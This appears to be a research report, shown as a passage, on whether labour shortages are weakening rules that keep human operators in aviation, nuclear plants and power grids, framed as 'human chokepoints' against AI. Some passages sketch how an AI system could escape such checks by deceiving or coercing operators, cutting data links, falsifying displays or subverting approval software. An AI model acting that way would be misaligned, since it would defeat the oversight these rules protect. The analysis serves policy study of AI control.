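### Whether airlines are running out of pilots

Forecasts of pilot demand don't measure a shortage, though people often quote them as if they did. In its 2025 outlook, Boeing estimated that the world will need 660,000 new pilots over the following twenty years, about two-thirds of them to replace pilots who leave. The figure doesn't show how many of those jobs airlines will fail to fill, and Boeing bases it partly on how many aircraft it expects airlines to buy.

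In 2022, the consultancy Oliver Wyman predicted a worldwide shortfall of nearly 80,000 pilots by 2032 unless demand fell or training expanded. The pilots' union ALPA disputes that the United States has a shortage. It points out that the government issued about 10,000 airline pilot certificates a year in 2022 and 2023, and blames cancelled regional services on poor pay and management.

Events have mostly supported ALPA. When large U.S. airlines hired thousands of pilots from regional airlines after the pandemic, several regional airlines raised starting pay sharply and more people trained as pilots. Hiring slowed in 2024, partly because Boeing delivered aircraft late. The United States kept its rule that most new airline pilots need 1,500 flight hours, although regional airlines wanted it relaxed. Higher pay can take years to produce experienced captains, but this shortage was too mild to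 put much pressure on the two-pilot rule.

Age limits affect the supply more quickly. ICAO bars airline pilots from international flights once they turn 65. In 2023 the US House voted to raise the American limit to 67, but the law Congress passed in 2024 kept it at 65. In 2025 the ICAO assembly declined a proposal from the airlines' association, IATA, to raise the international limit to 67. Raising the limit would add at most two years' worth of pilots, once, and many of them would retire anyway or fail a medical.

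The age rules also make single-pilot flight less useful as a remedy for an ageing workforce. ICAO lets pilots aged 60 to 64 fly commercially on international routes only in a crew of at least two. If an airline switched to single-pilot flight, it could no longer use its oldest pilots on those routes unless ICAO changed that rule.

Japan has more reason to worry about a pilot shortage. Its major airlines hired heavily around the boom of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The transport ministry expects many of those pilots to retire around 2030 and has estimated that airlines will then need roughly 400 new pilots a year. The state's Civil Aviation College admits 108 students a year, so private schools and the airlines' own training programmes have to supply most of the rest.

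In 2015 Japan raised its age limit so that airline pilots could work until they were 67. Other countries don't have to accept pilots over 65, so the change helps mainly with domestic flights. As with its train drivers, Japan has kept the job and made more people eligible for it. An older pilot must fly with a younger one, so this approach depends on keeping two pilots in the cockpit.

### Too few controllers

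Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and sequence them for landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs most controllers in the United States. It had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and 4,000 people in training, according to the workforce plan it released in May (FAA, 2026). About 1,000 of the trainees had qualified elsewhere and were training at a new facility, because controllers, like German signallers, have to learn each place they work.

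The FAA's plan lowered its target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563. This cut the shortfall from about 3,600 to 1,600 without adding any controllers. The FAA attributes the lower target to better scheduling and staffing models. AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* reports that the agency had agreed on the old target with the controllers' union but did not involve the union in setting the new one.

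A lower hiring target may be partly justified, since a National Academies review found too many controllers at some facilities and too few at others. But many controllers still work six-day weeks. In 2024, controllers worked 2.2 million hours of overtime at a cost of $200 million, according to *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe* (Cooper, 2026).

The US shortage of air traffic controllers results mainly from slow training and interrupted hiring. More than 10,000 people applied in one recruitment round in early 2025, but roughly a third of recruits have failed the FAA's academy in recent years, and others fail later during facility training. Certification can take more than two years. The FAA can hire only US citizens, applicants must normally be under 31, and controllers must retire at 56.

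Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* that the FAA hired 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026. If a third failed at the academy and a fifth of the rest failed later, about 1,190 would qualify. Some of them would replace retiring controllers, so the shortage could last for years even with record recruitment.

The FAA has raised starting pay at the academy by 30% and offers controllers who could retire an extra 20% of their base pay for each year they stay, according to Reuters' *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* (2026). The agency lost 400 to 500 trainees during the government shutdown in late 2025, when controllers went unpaid. As absences rose that November, the government ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 large airports by as much as 6%. The number of human controllers therefore limits how many flights can operate today.

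Europe has no common staffing target like the FAA's. EU reviewers instead compare each national service's controller numbers with its own plans, and have repeatedly found fewer controllers than planned. Delays from restrictions on traffic between airports averaged about two minutes per flight in 2024, roughly four times the EU target. A lack of staff and capacity contributed, as did bad weather and strikes.

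European controllers usually need two to three years to qualify. The EU sets no common retirement age, and France requires its controllers to retire at 59. When too few controllers are available, a supervisor merges neighbouring blocks of airspace and limits the number of flights entering them, because one team can safely follow only a limited number of aircraft. The shortage therefore delays flights before it threatens the requirement for a human controller.

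### Remote and digital towers

Tower controllers have traditionally watched the runway through a window. With a remote tower, cameras on a mast send a panoramic picture to a controller who may be hundreds of kilometres away. Software can label aircraft on the screens and highlight movement, but the controller still gives the clearances.

Sweden put the first remote air traffic control tower system into service in 2015, when controllers in Sundsvall took over the airport at Örnsköldsvik. In 2021, controllers at Swanwick took over London City Airport, about 115 kilometres away. Norway and Germany have also opened remote centres that serve several airports. The United States has been slower, and the FAA's long trial at Leesburg, Virginia, ended in 2023 without an approved system.

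Controlling airports remotely does not necessarily reduce the number of controllers needed. If each airport still has its own controller on duty, the main benefit is that controllers qualified for several airports can cover for one another. Staffing needs fall more when one controller handles several airports at once. European trials have tested this with up to three small airports, but most operational centres still assign each controller one airport at a time.

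For example, three quiet airports that each open for 112 hours a week need 12 controllers if each can cover 28 hours. If one controller at a time handled all three airports, four would be enough. In practice the centre would also need a second controller on call, because two airports might have emergencies at the same time.

A state trying to limit AI might find such a centre easier to staff than three separate towers. But, as with a single control room for several power stations, an AI system would need to deceive or coerce fewer people.

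### Why the two-pilot rule has held

An airline that flies abroad needs the consent of other governments, so Japan couldn't use one-pilot cruise to solve its pilot shortage on flights to Los Angeles without American agreement. The EU already bars 154 airlines, mostly because of poor safety oversight in their home countries, according to Al Bayan's *تحديث أوروبي جديد لقائمة السلامة الجوية يشمل 154 شركة محظورة* (2026). It judges airlines largely by ICAO standards. A country that approved one-pilot cruise by itself could find its airlines unable to fly the long routes where the change would save money.

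Most infrastructure lacks this protection. A power station operates within one country, so its government could drop a requirement for human operators without other countries' agreement. States that wanted to preserve such a requirement would have to agree on the kind of inspections and penalties that aviation largely has already.

Aviation accidents are also hard to hide. A crash can kill hundreds of people, investigators publish the causes, and a regulator who had removed a pilot would have to answer for that decision. By contrast, a power grid that stopped depending on people might run more reliably than before, so voters would see no accident that showed they had lost the protection against AI.

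A second pilot also costs little per passenger. If an extra long-haul pilot costs an airline $300 an hour, a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers costs $12 more per passenger. Few governments would risk a crash to save that, particularly while manufacturers cannot show that flying with a reduced crew is as safe.

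## Licensed operators in nuclear plants and power grids

A large American nuclear reactor is not allowed to run without licensed operators in its control room, and in practice it couldn't run for long without them. Transmission grids depend on their control rooms in much the same way, so these jobs are the closest existing thing to human chokepoints. Regulators have begun to accept much smaller crews for new kinds of reactor. They seem to have done so mainly because the old crew sizes would make small reactors too expensive and because the new designs rely less on people in an accident. A shortage of operators appears to have played little part.

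### What a reactor's crew does

A reactor operator watches the instruments, starts and stops equipment, and changes the reactor's power, for instance by moving the control rods that absorb neutrons. A senior operator directs the crew and decides what to do when something goes wrong. In an emergency, the plant may depart from its licence terms only if a senior operator approves.

Automatic systems already hold a large reactor at steady power and shut it down within seconds if pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. If the whole crew walked out, the reactor might keep producing electricity for some time, but sooner or later a fault would shut it down and nobody would be there to restart it. Even after shutdown, the fuel would keep giving off heat, so the plant would need cooling and eventually repairs.

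Most licence candidates have already worked at a power plant or on naval reactors. They train for about 18 months to two years, partly on a simulator of their plant's control room. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires them to pass a written exam and a practical test. In a typical year more than nine in ten pass, but this rate overstates how many trainees succeed, because plants withdraw weak candidates before the exam. The licence lasts six years and is valid only at the plant named on it. To keep it, operators take a practical test every year and a written exam every two years.

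Nuclear operations jobs are well paid. The head of a nuclear training programme told Connecticut Public that they typically start at $109,000 a year plus overtime (*Does CT have enough workers to fuel a nuclear energy future?*, 2026).

### How many operators a plant must have

Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required one operator at the controls and a senior operator at the plant or on call. It concluded after the accident that this was too few, and in 1983 it set minimum crews for every shift, as NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) recounts. The minimum depends on how many reactors are running and how many control rooms they have. These are the figures when every reactor on the site is running:

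| Reactors | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The NRC also expects a plant to have enough licensed people for five rotating shifts, so a site with one reactor needs at least 20. Most plants employ more than the minimum.

The table only covers plants with up to three reactors, which became a problem for NuScale, an American company that designed a plant with up to twelve small reactors in one building. If each reactor needed the crew of a single large one, the plant would have 48 licensed operators on every shift. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan for three operators per shift for the whole plant. At 77 megawatts each, twelve of NuScale's reactors would produce about as much electricity as one large reactor, which needs four operators.

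NuScale also won permission to operate without a shift technical advisor, an engineer whom plants added after Three Mile Island to help the crew understand an accident. According to the NRC's guidance, the agency's staff relied on tests of a crew in a simulated control room, the design's lower need for human action, and the time the crew would have to call for help, none of which concerns how easy operators are to recruit.

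### The new American rules

NuScale had to justify an exception to the existing rules on crew size. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, sets no fixed crew size, so applicants don't need an exception. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Action Forum (2026), a policy group in Washington. Each applicant proposes a crew and supports the proposal with studies of the operators' workload, and the NRC approves or rejects it.

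Part 53 divides plants into two classes. In an "interaction-dependent" plant, people may have to act to limit an accident, so operators still need individual licences. A "self-reliant" plant's design meets the safety criteria without any human action, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The federal regulation *Generally licensed reactor operators* (eCFR) grants a general licence to anyone at such a plant whose job may involve operating the controls. The plant sends the NRC a list of their names once a year.

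A third set of rules, Part 57, would cover microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), a qualifying reactor could contain no more than ten metric tons of nuclear fuel material, and an accident could expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation. The average American receives that dose in less than two years.

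| | Large reactors today (Part 50) | Advanced reactors (Part 53) | Microreactors (proposed Part 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | In force | In force since April | Final rule due by 23 November |
| Crew size | Fixed minimum | Set plant by plant | Set to suit the design |
| Operator's licence | Individual | Individual or general | Individual or general |
| Operator's location | At the plant | At the plant or possibly elsewhere | At the plant, elsewhere, or no operator in routine control |

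The NRC had not issued the final Part 57 rule by early October. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different rule, on data from government test reactors, as the first major reactor rule the agency has completed under President Trump's 2025 order to speed up licensing.

### Whether a reactor may run remotely or by itself

All American commercial reactors have operators on site today, but the NRC's Part 53 leaves room for running one without them. The eCFR section *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires that licensed operators be able to shut the reactor down immediately "from their location" and that staff at a self-reliant plant monitor it continually. The NRC's guidance lists what its reviewers should ask for if a company wants to control several sites from one room.

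The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would go further by letting companies include features for off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors. The NRC asked for public comments on this point, so the final rule could be stricter.

NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) explains that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to license anyone who operates a reactor's controls. But this requirement does not mean that someone has to operate them. If software made every adjustment, the owner could comply even if its licensed staff never used the controls. Unlike the older rules, Part 53 already lets a reactor change its output automatically in response to signals from the grid, provided that an automatic system or a licensed person can reject an unsafe demand.

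The NRC notes that very long periods may pass before anyone has to adjust some microreactors by hand. Under the proposed microreactor rules, a general licence would stay valid as long as the holder's job might require it at some point. Companies would give the exams themselves, using NRC-approved methods, and general licence holders would not need the medical examination that other operators must pass.

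That may be reasonable for preventing accidents, since the operators are not supposed to matter to safety. But the lighter rules, like the American exception for equally safe one-person trains, would defeat the purpose of a mandate meant to limit AI. The ability to shut down a reactor would still be useful against an AI system that relied on its electricity. However, an operator in another city can shut it down only if the data link works, and an AI system might be able to cut the link or falsify what the operator sees.

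Part 53 keeps one requirement for physical presence. According to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a licensed person must supervise in person when workers load or move fuel in the reactor, except in designs that refuel while running. A microreactor that arrives from the factory with all its fuel inside might not need this supervision for years.

### The grid control room

Electricity grids store very little energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. A mismatch changes the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. If the frequency changes too much, power stations disconnect to protect their equipment.

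System operators in the grid's control room decide which power stations to keep in reserve, when a line may go out of service for repair, and how to redirect power when a line is close to overheating. As a last resort, they cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Software already sends corrections to power stations every few seconds and calculates the cheapest safe mix of generation every few minutes, so operators spend much of their time checking its results and handling what it does not cover.

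In the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 2025, human operators mattered most in restoring power. The grid collapsed within seconds, too quickly for anyone in a control room to stop it. Restoring it took until the early hours of the next day because operators had to restart power stations in sequence and reconnect the network piece by piece. If an AI system could keep a grid running but not restart one, people would still be needed for restarts, but their skills would fade during the first long period without a blackout.

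North American grids must staff their control rooms with certified operators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body overseen by federal regulators, runs the exams and enforces the requirement. Certificates last three years, and operators renew them through continuing training. Congress made such standards enforceable after the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people. Operators in Ohio had failed to see it coming because their alarm software had stopped working.

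NERC's rule specifies who may do the job but sets no minimum number of operators per shift. A company could comply with a very small crew if software did most of the work. The grid rule is therefore easier to satisfy than the nuclear one when staff are short, and also easier to weaken in practice without changing its text.

The European Union has no common exam. A 2017 regulation requires each national transmission company to train and certify its own operators, and the certificates last at most five years. A government that wanted to use these jobs to limit AI might not want the company to certify its own staff, since the company would also gain from automating their work.

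### Who will fill the jobs

Nuclear workers in the United States are older than energy workers in general, but the available figures do not show a wave of retirements in progress. Connecticut Public cites the Department of Energy's finding that 60% of nuclear workers are aged 30 to 54, and that the industry has 23% fewer workers under 30 than the energy workforce as a whole. Workers aged 30 to 54 are at least ten years from 65. The lack of young workers is the more serious problem, because its effects will appear when that group retires. These figures cover everyone from welders to managers, and the age mix in control rooms could differ. There is even less public evidence about grid operators.

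New England's shortage of nuclear staff stems more from past closures than from ageing. Sukesh Aghara, a nuclear engineer at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, notes that the region shut reactors in Maine, Vermont, Massachusetts and Connecticut. Few students will train for an industry that is closing down. Emma Cimino, who runs Connecticut's energy department, warns that advanced reactors will spread only as fast as the workforce that builds and operates them grows.

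France has the largest nuclear industry in Europe, with about 220,000 workers. In 2023 the industry estimated that it would need to hire around 60,000 people in its core trades over ten years, about half to replace people who leave and half for new work, including six planned reactors. Most of these jobs are in construction and maintenance. In France, unlike in the United States, the employer authorises operators to run a reactor, under the regulator's supervision.

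Japan lost skills because its reactors stood idle. It had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident in 2011 and had restarted only 15 by early 2026. When the Onagawa plant restarted a reactor in 2024, after more than 13 years, roughly 40% of its operators had reportedly never run one. They had practised on simulators and visited other plants. Recruitment also suffered, with attendance at the industry's student job fairs falling from about 1,900 in the year before the accident to about 500 in the year after. The number of young people in Japan did not fall suddenly that year, so the industry's reputation must explain almost all of the drop.

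South Korea's nuclear workforce fell from about 37,000 in 2016 to about 35,000 in 2020, while the government was planning to phase out nuclear power. The country has since returned to building reactors and needs recruits just as its working-age population is starting to shrink quickly. But it needs few licensed operators. By the American minimum for single reactors, its 26 reactors would require 520, or about one in every 46,000 people of working age in 2050. Even if the true number were five times as high, better pay and early training could probably fill the posts.

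China faces the opposite problem from Japan because it has approved ten or more reactors a year since 2022. By the same American minimum, ten reactors need 200 licensed operators. China has plenty of engineering graduates, but a new plant also needs experienced staff, who have to come from operating plants that then need replacements. This would strain the industry even if China's population were growing.

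Belgium and the Netherlands are trying to rebuild their nuclear expertise during a wave of retirements. Tom Clarijs, of the training academy at Belgium's nuclear research centre, said in IO+'s *Dutch nuclear revival has a people problem, not a tech one* (2026) that a reactor built today should run for 60 to 80 years, or three careers. A plant that opens in 2035 would need to recruit much of its last crew from people not yet born. Low birth rates most threaten a rule requiring human operators at that stage, and no government can yet know how many candidates it will have.

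### Competition from data centres

Data centres increase demand for electricity and also hire some of the people who could work in power plants or on the grid. They need electricians, control engineers and technicians who are used to following strict procedures, and veterans of naval reactors suit them well. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre owners, about half of owners have said they struggle to find qualified candidates.

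Data centre companies can afford to outbid a power plant for technicians. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock at $70 a megawatt-hour spends about $61 million a year on electricity. Paying 20 technicians an extra $100,000 a year each would cost $2 million, equal to about 3% of the electricity bill.

Licensed operators have some reason to stay, because their licences aren't valid at other sites. Trainees and electricians can leave more easily, so the competition probably hurts future recruitment more than it reduces current control room staff. Microsoft has also agreed to buy the output of a Three Mile Island reactor that its owner plans to restart, and that reactor will need its own full crew.

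### Shortage, cost or safer designs

The NRC has kept its 1983 minimum for control-room staffing at large reactors, which employ nearly all of the licensed operators. If a shortage of operators were driving the new rules, the NRC would probably have relaxed that minimum first. In July 2026 it proposed 17 changes to the rules for conventional reactors. The changes that Power Magazine singles out include siting, emergency planning and licence renewal, but not control-room crews. One change would let companies use alternatives to some fixed requirements, so it might eventually affect staffing.

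The cost of operators explains much more. Suppose a reactor runs 90% of the time and needs 20 licensed operators, who each cost $150,000 a year.

| | Operators | Cost per megawatt-hour | If their pay doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1,100-megawatt reactor | 20 | $0.35 | $0.69 |
| One 5-megawatt microreactor | 20 | $76 | $152 |
| Ten 5-megawatt microreactors sharing one post | 5 | $1.90 | $3.80 |

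Doubling operators' pay would barely affect a large reactor's finances. A microreactor with a full crew could not stay in business even at today's pay, because the crew would cost $76 per megawatt-hour, more than the wholesale price of electricity in most of the United States. Microreactor developers would therefore ask for smaller crews even in a country with plenty of young workers.

Scarcity and cost are harder to separate if microreactors become common. The Trump administration wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, which means adding about 300,000 megawatts. At the legal minimum for staffing, supplying this would take about 5,500 more licensed operators with large reactors and 1.2 million with 5-megawatt reactors. No country could train 1.2 million operators, but that shortage would result from the reactors' small size rather than the size of the population.

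The NRC thinks it can agree to smaller crews because new designs are safer. Few people in the American industry were planning new plants in 2005, but the NRC's guidance on exemptions from that year already gave advanced designs and automation as reasons why crews might change. The latest guidance says the old crew numbers might be too high or too low for a new design. Passive safety, in which gravity or natural circulation cools the reactor without pumps or people, gives the regulator grounds to allow a smaller crew, but the owner's reason for wanting one is to save money.

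The NRC expects Part 57 to save $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, mainly because companies would need fewer exemptions and reviews would be shorter. This estimate is not about operators either. The government's stated aims are to deploy reactors quickly and increase the energy supply.

Staff shortages and budget cuts at the regulator could weaken rules that require human operators, even where plants have no trouble hiring. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than usual and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were among the agency's most experienced. An agency with too few examiners has a practical reason to let companies test their own operators, although the NRC justifies this change by the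 lower risk of the reactors.

The international comparison also counts against demography as the main cause. The United States, whose working-age population is still growing, has made substantial progress towards allowing remote and autonomous reactors. Japan's utilities responded to their loss of skills by sending inexperienced operators to train on simulators and at other plants. The evidence that shortages have an effect would be stronger if the owner of a large reactor asked to run with fewer people because it could not fill its shifts. For two decades, such owners have been able to apply for an exemption, but the best-known approval went to NuScale, which had no plant to staff.

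## Unstaffed substations, remotely run plants and rules on human presence

Most electrical substations already run with nobody on site, while reactors without on-site operators are still a proposal in the United States. A substation changes the voltage of electricity and switches lines in and out of service. People in a distant control room supervise it, often along with hundreds of other substations. A rule requiring human control can therefore stay in force while almost all the operators' jobs disappear.

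### How a station runs without staff

Sensors in a substation measure voltage, current, transformer temperature and the position of each circuit breaker, a large switch that can interrupt the current. A small computer on site sends these readings to the control room. To disconnect a line, an operator there selects its breaker on a screen and confirms the command, and a motor or spring opens it. If lightning strikes the line, protection equipment opens the breaker in a fraction of a second, without a command from the control room.

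Hydropower stations, wind farms and waterworks use similar links. A hydropower operator can start a turbine from another city, and the equipment matches the turbine's generator to the grid's frequency before connecting it. Wind turbines automatically turn to face the wind and stop in storms, and remote staff restart them after minor faults. In a waterworks, level sensors switch the pumps on and off, though people still deliver chemicals and clean the tanks.

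Once commands travel over a data link, a company can also merge its control rooms. In the mid-2010s Pacific Gas and Electric, which serves much of northern California, replaced about a dozen local control centres with three. Austria's Verbund runs its Danube power stations from one room in Vienna. Such mergers don't conflict with North America's certification rule for grid operators, because the rule sets no minimum crew size.

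State Grid, which supplies most of China, used to keep several people on every shift at its larger substations. From about 2010 it moved the monitoring to regional control centres and gave each travelling maintenance team a group of stations. There seems to be no public count of the posts this removed. State Grid's total headcount is not a substitute, because it also includes staff in construction, sales and equipment manufacturing.

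A hypothetical utility with 100 substations initially keeps one attendant on duty at each station around the clock, which takes five employees per post, or 500 in total.

| | Staffed stations | Remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Substation attendants | 500 | 0 |
| Control-room operators | 15 | 20 |
| Travelling repair and switching crews | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 575 | 100 |

The utility employs 83% fewer people, but a person still confirms every planned switching operation. Most of the remaining employees work in the travelling crews.

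### Japan's chief electrical engineers

Japan's Electricity Business Act requires the owner of a power station, a substation, or a building or factory that takes power at more than 600 volts to appoint a licensed chief electrical engineer to supervise the safety of the equipment's construction, maintenance and operation. The economy ministry, METI, has relaxed the details of this requirement several times because of labor shortages. A survey for METI found a comparable duty in South Korea but none in the United States, Britain, Germany or France.

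The duty has never required a separate engineer for every site. In 1965 the government let owners of small installations hire an outside engineer instead of appointing their own. METI says the government feared that small firms could not afford their own engineer and would appoint nobody. Japan's working-age population was still growing, so this first large relaxation was a response to cost rather than to a shrinking workforce.

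Owners now outsource the work at about 90% of roughly 900,000 sites. Two groups of associations handle about two-thirds of these contracts with some 11,000 engineers, or about 50 sites per engineer. A points system limits each engineer to fewer than 33 points. An ordinary site, which takes about five hours to inspect, counts as one point, and smaller sites count as less.

METI's recent changes stretch each engineer further, and it labels all four of these as responses to the labor shortage:

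| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Experience needed for outsourced work | Three to five years, depending on the licence | Two years, with practical training (2024) |
| Who must be within two hours of a centrally managed site | The chief engineer | A trained technician, if the engineer supervises remotely (June 2022) |
| Visits to outsourced sites | Usually monthly | Every three months, with remote monitoring and a plan for replacing old equipment (fiscal 2025) |
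| Centrally managed sites per chief engineer | Six as a guideline | Published criteria for seven or more (January 2026) |

An owner who wants one engineer to cover seven or more sites must show that the workload is manageable and have enough staff to respond if an earthquake damages several sites at once.

Since December 2023, companies with advanced safety technology have been able to skip some government reviews, but Japan's industry ministry (METI) still requires them by law to appoint a chief engineer.

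METI made these changes in an order similar to the one railways followed when they ran short of drivers. It first made it easier to qualify and let a less qualified person stand in on site, and only later replaced visits with sensors. But the 1965 reform reduced the number of engineers needed long before these changes, so shortage is not the only reason such posts are cut.

### How real the shortage of engineers was

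In March 2023 METI forecast that without new measures Japan would be short of about 1,000 engineers with the middle grade of licence in fiscal 2030, and about 800 with the lowest. It attributed the first shortage mainly to the growth of solar and wind power, and the second to population decline. According to minutes published by METI, an official said he had heard that owners in one region already could not find anyone to appoint.

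In September 2023 the electrical safety associations, which do much of the outsourced work, expected to be about 500 people short in fiscal 2030, but by March 2025 they expected no shortage. METI credits the relaxed rules, recruitment campaigns and remote monitoring for the improvement.

Making the exams easier to take probably helped a great deal. METI began holding the exam for the lowest-grade licence twice a year in fiscal 2022 and let candidates take it on a computer from the following year. The number of new licences at that grade then more than doubled. The number of engineers in the two main groups of associations had been falling but rose in fiscal 2024.

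Many qualified people also choose other work. METI earlier forecast that although plenty of people held the lowest licence, too few of them would work for safety firms from about 2020. Pay may be part of the reason. In a METI comparison, Japanese electrical safety staff earned about 10% more than the average worker, while those in the United States, Britain, Germany and Denmark earned 34 to 41% more. The comparison combines surveys that cover somewhat different jobs, so the exact gap is uncertain.

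The falling number of young people in Japan will matter more later. Thirty-one schools and colleges gave up their accredited courses for chief engineers between fiscal 2021 and 2024, and METI blames falling applications and a shortage of teachers.

METI's latest forecast covers everyone who works on electrical safety, including the people who build and repair lines. Japan has 191,000 of these workers now. Without AI, robots or other measures, METI expects Japan to have 178,000 in 2040 but to need 227,000. Growing demand accounts for 36,000 of the 49,000 shortfall, or nearly three-quarters, and the shrinking workforce accounts for the other 13,000.

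### The review of rules on human presence

The chief engineer's post also came under a much wider review. According to the Digital Agency's *Review of analog regulations Status Dashboard*, a government commission that sat from 2021 to 2023 planned to review about 10,000 provisions that require, for example, visual inspection or full-time staff. The Digital Agency defines a visual-inspection rule as one that requires a person to go to a site and judge by eye whether it meets a standard.

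The government first gave itself until June 2025 and then brought the deadline forward by a year. By the end of September 2025 the Digital Agency had counted 12,205 provisions in laws, notices and circulars:

| Type of rule | Provisions | Needing change | Changed by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 3,546 | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| Periodic inspection | 1,495 | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| Resident or full-time staff | 1,371 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
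| On-site audit | 161 | 141 | 141 |
| Other, such as paper notices and floppy disks | 5,632 | 3,830 | 3,718 |
| Total | 12,205 | 8,162 | 8,017 |

Ministries decided that 351 of the rules on resident or full-time staff needed no change, and they have changed all the rest remarkably quickly. Changing a rule does not necessarily eliminate a job, however. One plan for electrical contractors, for instance, was to clarify that a qualified electrician could in effect serve several offices if the company kept its records in one place. The totals don't show how many jobs the rules protected.

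Labor shortage was a stated reason for parts of the review. The government's 2022 digital plan, in its entry on chief engineers, cites staff shortages as a reason to reconsider the rules on presence and inspection. But the Digital Agency's guide for local governments opens with the speed of technological progress. The programme also abolishes requirements to use floppy disks, so it was plainly about more than ageing, and a country with plenty of young inspectors might want most of the same changes.

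These rules seem to have been easier to change than the two-pilot rule for airliners. A ministry could often revise a notice or an interpretation without a vote in parliament, and no foreign government had to agree. A mandate to limit AI would be just as easy to change if it rested on such notices.

### Work that still needs hands

Remote control covers only equipment with a motor and a data link. When a storm brings a tree down on a line, a crew has to clear the tree and rejoin the wires. Workers also have to replace failed transformers, often using a crane and a special lorry. Before repairs, they lock switches open and connect the line to earth so that nobody can energise it by mistake. After a blackout, operators can close many breakers remotely, but substations rely on batteries while the grid is down. If the batteries run out, people have to bring generators or operate the switches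 by hand.

Japan is already short of people for this kind of work. In a survey of electrical contractors reported by METI, about 70% said they were short of staff, and nearly 80% of those that had tried to recruit missed their targets. Electricians rank 41st out of 51 trades in the government's daily pay rates for public works, so low pay may also explain much of the shortage. Letting one engineer supervise more sites does not increase the number of electricians available to repair them.

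Robots now do some of the inspection work. Wheeled robots in Chinese substations read gauges and use thermal cameras to find loose connections, and drones photograph power lines. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes robots that inspect transmission towers, pipelines and offshore wind farms. Handling equipment is harder for robots, and turning a valve in an unfamiliar place remains a serious challenge.

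In 2024 the railway company JR West began using a large robot on a crane arm to maintain equipment above its tracks. A worker in a cab controls the robot's arms while watching through cameras. The company expected the robot to cut the crew needed for such jobs by about 30%. A better control system could eventually replace the worker in the cab without any change to the robot's arms.

### Supervision and physical dependence

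Japan's chief engineers supervise equipment that does not physically depend on them. If one leaves, the transformers keep running, but the owner is breaking the law. The grid does physically depend on line crews. Without them, it may run normally for days or weeks, but each storm will put more of it out of service.

Sharma and Pursiainen, who focus on supervision, propose leaving split-second balancing of the grid to AI, letting people monitor routine operation and intervene, and requiring human approval before AI restores service after a failure. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. They reason that AI may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training data, although they accept that people also judge badly under stress. They based the proposal on existing standards and research and did not test it on a working grid.

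Human approval could prevent many mistakes, but an AI system that could rewrite or deceive the approval software would not need the person. The EU's AI Act does not ensure that a person is needed either. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that it allows fully automated operation of critical infrastructure as long as people can oversee the high-risk AI systems involved.

Supervisors may also approve whatever the machine suggests. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action after an attacker has tampered with the assistant's information. She is tired and short of time, and the advice looks consistent with normal procedure, so she accepts it. Such mistakes become more likely if shortages leave each operator with more stations to watch.

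An attack in Ukraine showed that control-room operators can do little once someone else controls their data links. On 23 December 2015 hackers broke into three regional electricity companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off power to roughly 225,000 customers. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across their screens and could not take back control. The hackers also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies couldn't close the breakers again from the control room.

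Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the companies restored power within about six hours. More than two months later, they were still operating some breakers manually. The companies recovered quickly because the equipment still had manual controls and their staff knew how to use them, and a more automated grid might have taken longer to restore.

The manual controls helped people against an attacker who could act only through a network. They would also help against an AI system with the same limitation, because crews could disconnect its data centres on site and keep the breakers open. But the grid would not need the crews for daily operation, so manual controls alone would not create a human chokepoint.

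A government could create one by requiring that certain breakers, such as those needed to restart the grid, have no remote control. Customers would wait longer for power after every ordinary blackout, because someone would have to drive to each site. The rule would also have to cover robots, or an owner short of crews could comply by sending a machine to turn the handle.

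## How many workers human chokepoints would require

A law requiring people to operate certain circuit breakers on the power grid might employ only a few thousand workers, whereas AI systems today depend on millions of people. The number of required operators would depend on what the law covers, but technology would still determine how many other people AI systems need. While that number remains in the millions, reserving 5,000 jobs for people adds almost nothing to AI systems' dependence on humans. If machines could do all the other work, AI systems would depend only on those 5,000 workers.

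### How many people AI systems need now

In their interview, Cotra and Lee both assume large numbers. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, though she gives no calculation. She thinks coerced workers and willing defectors would become a serious danger once only thousands or hundreds of people are needed. She imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work and people doing the rest, as in today's most automated factories, where someone still picks things up and puts them down.

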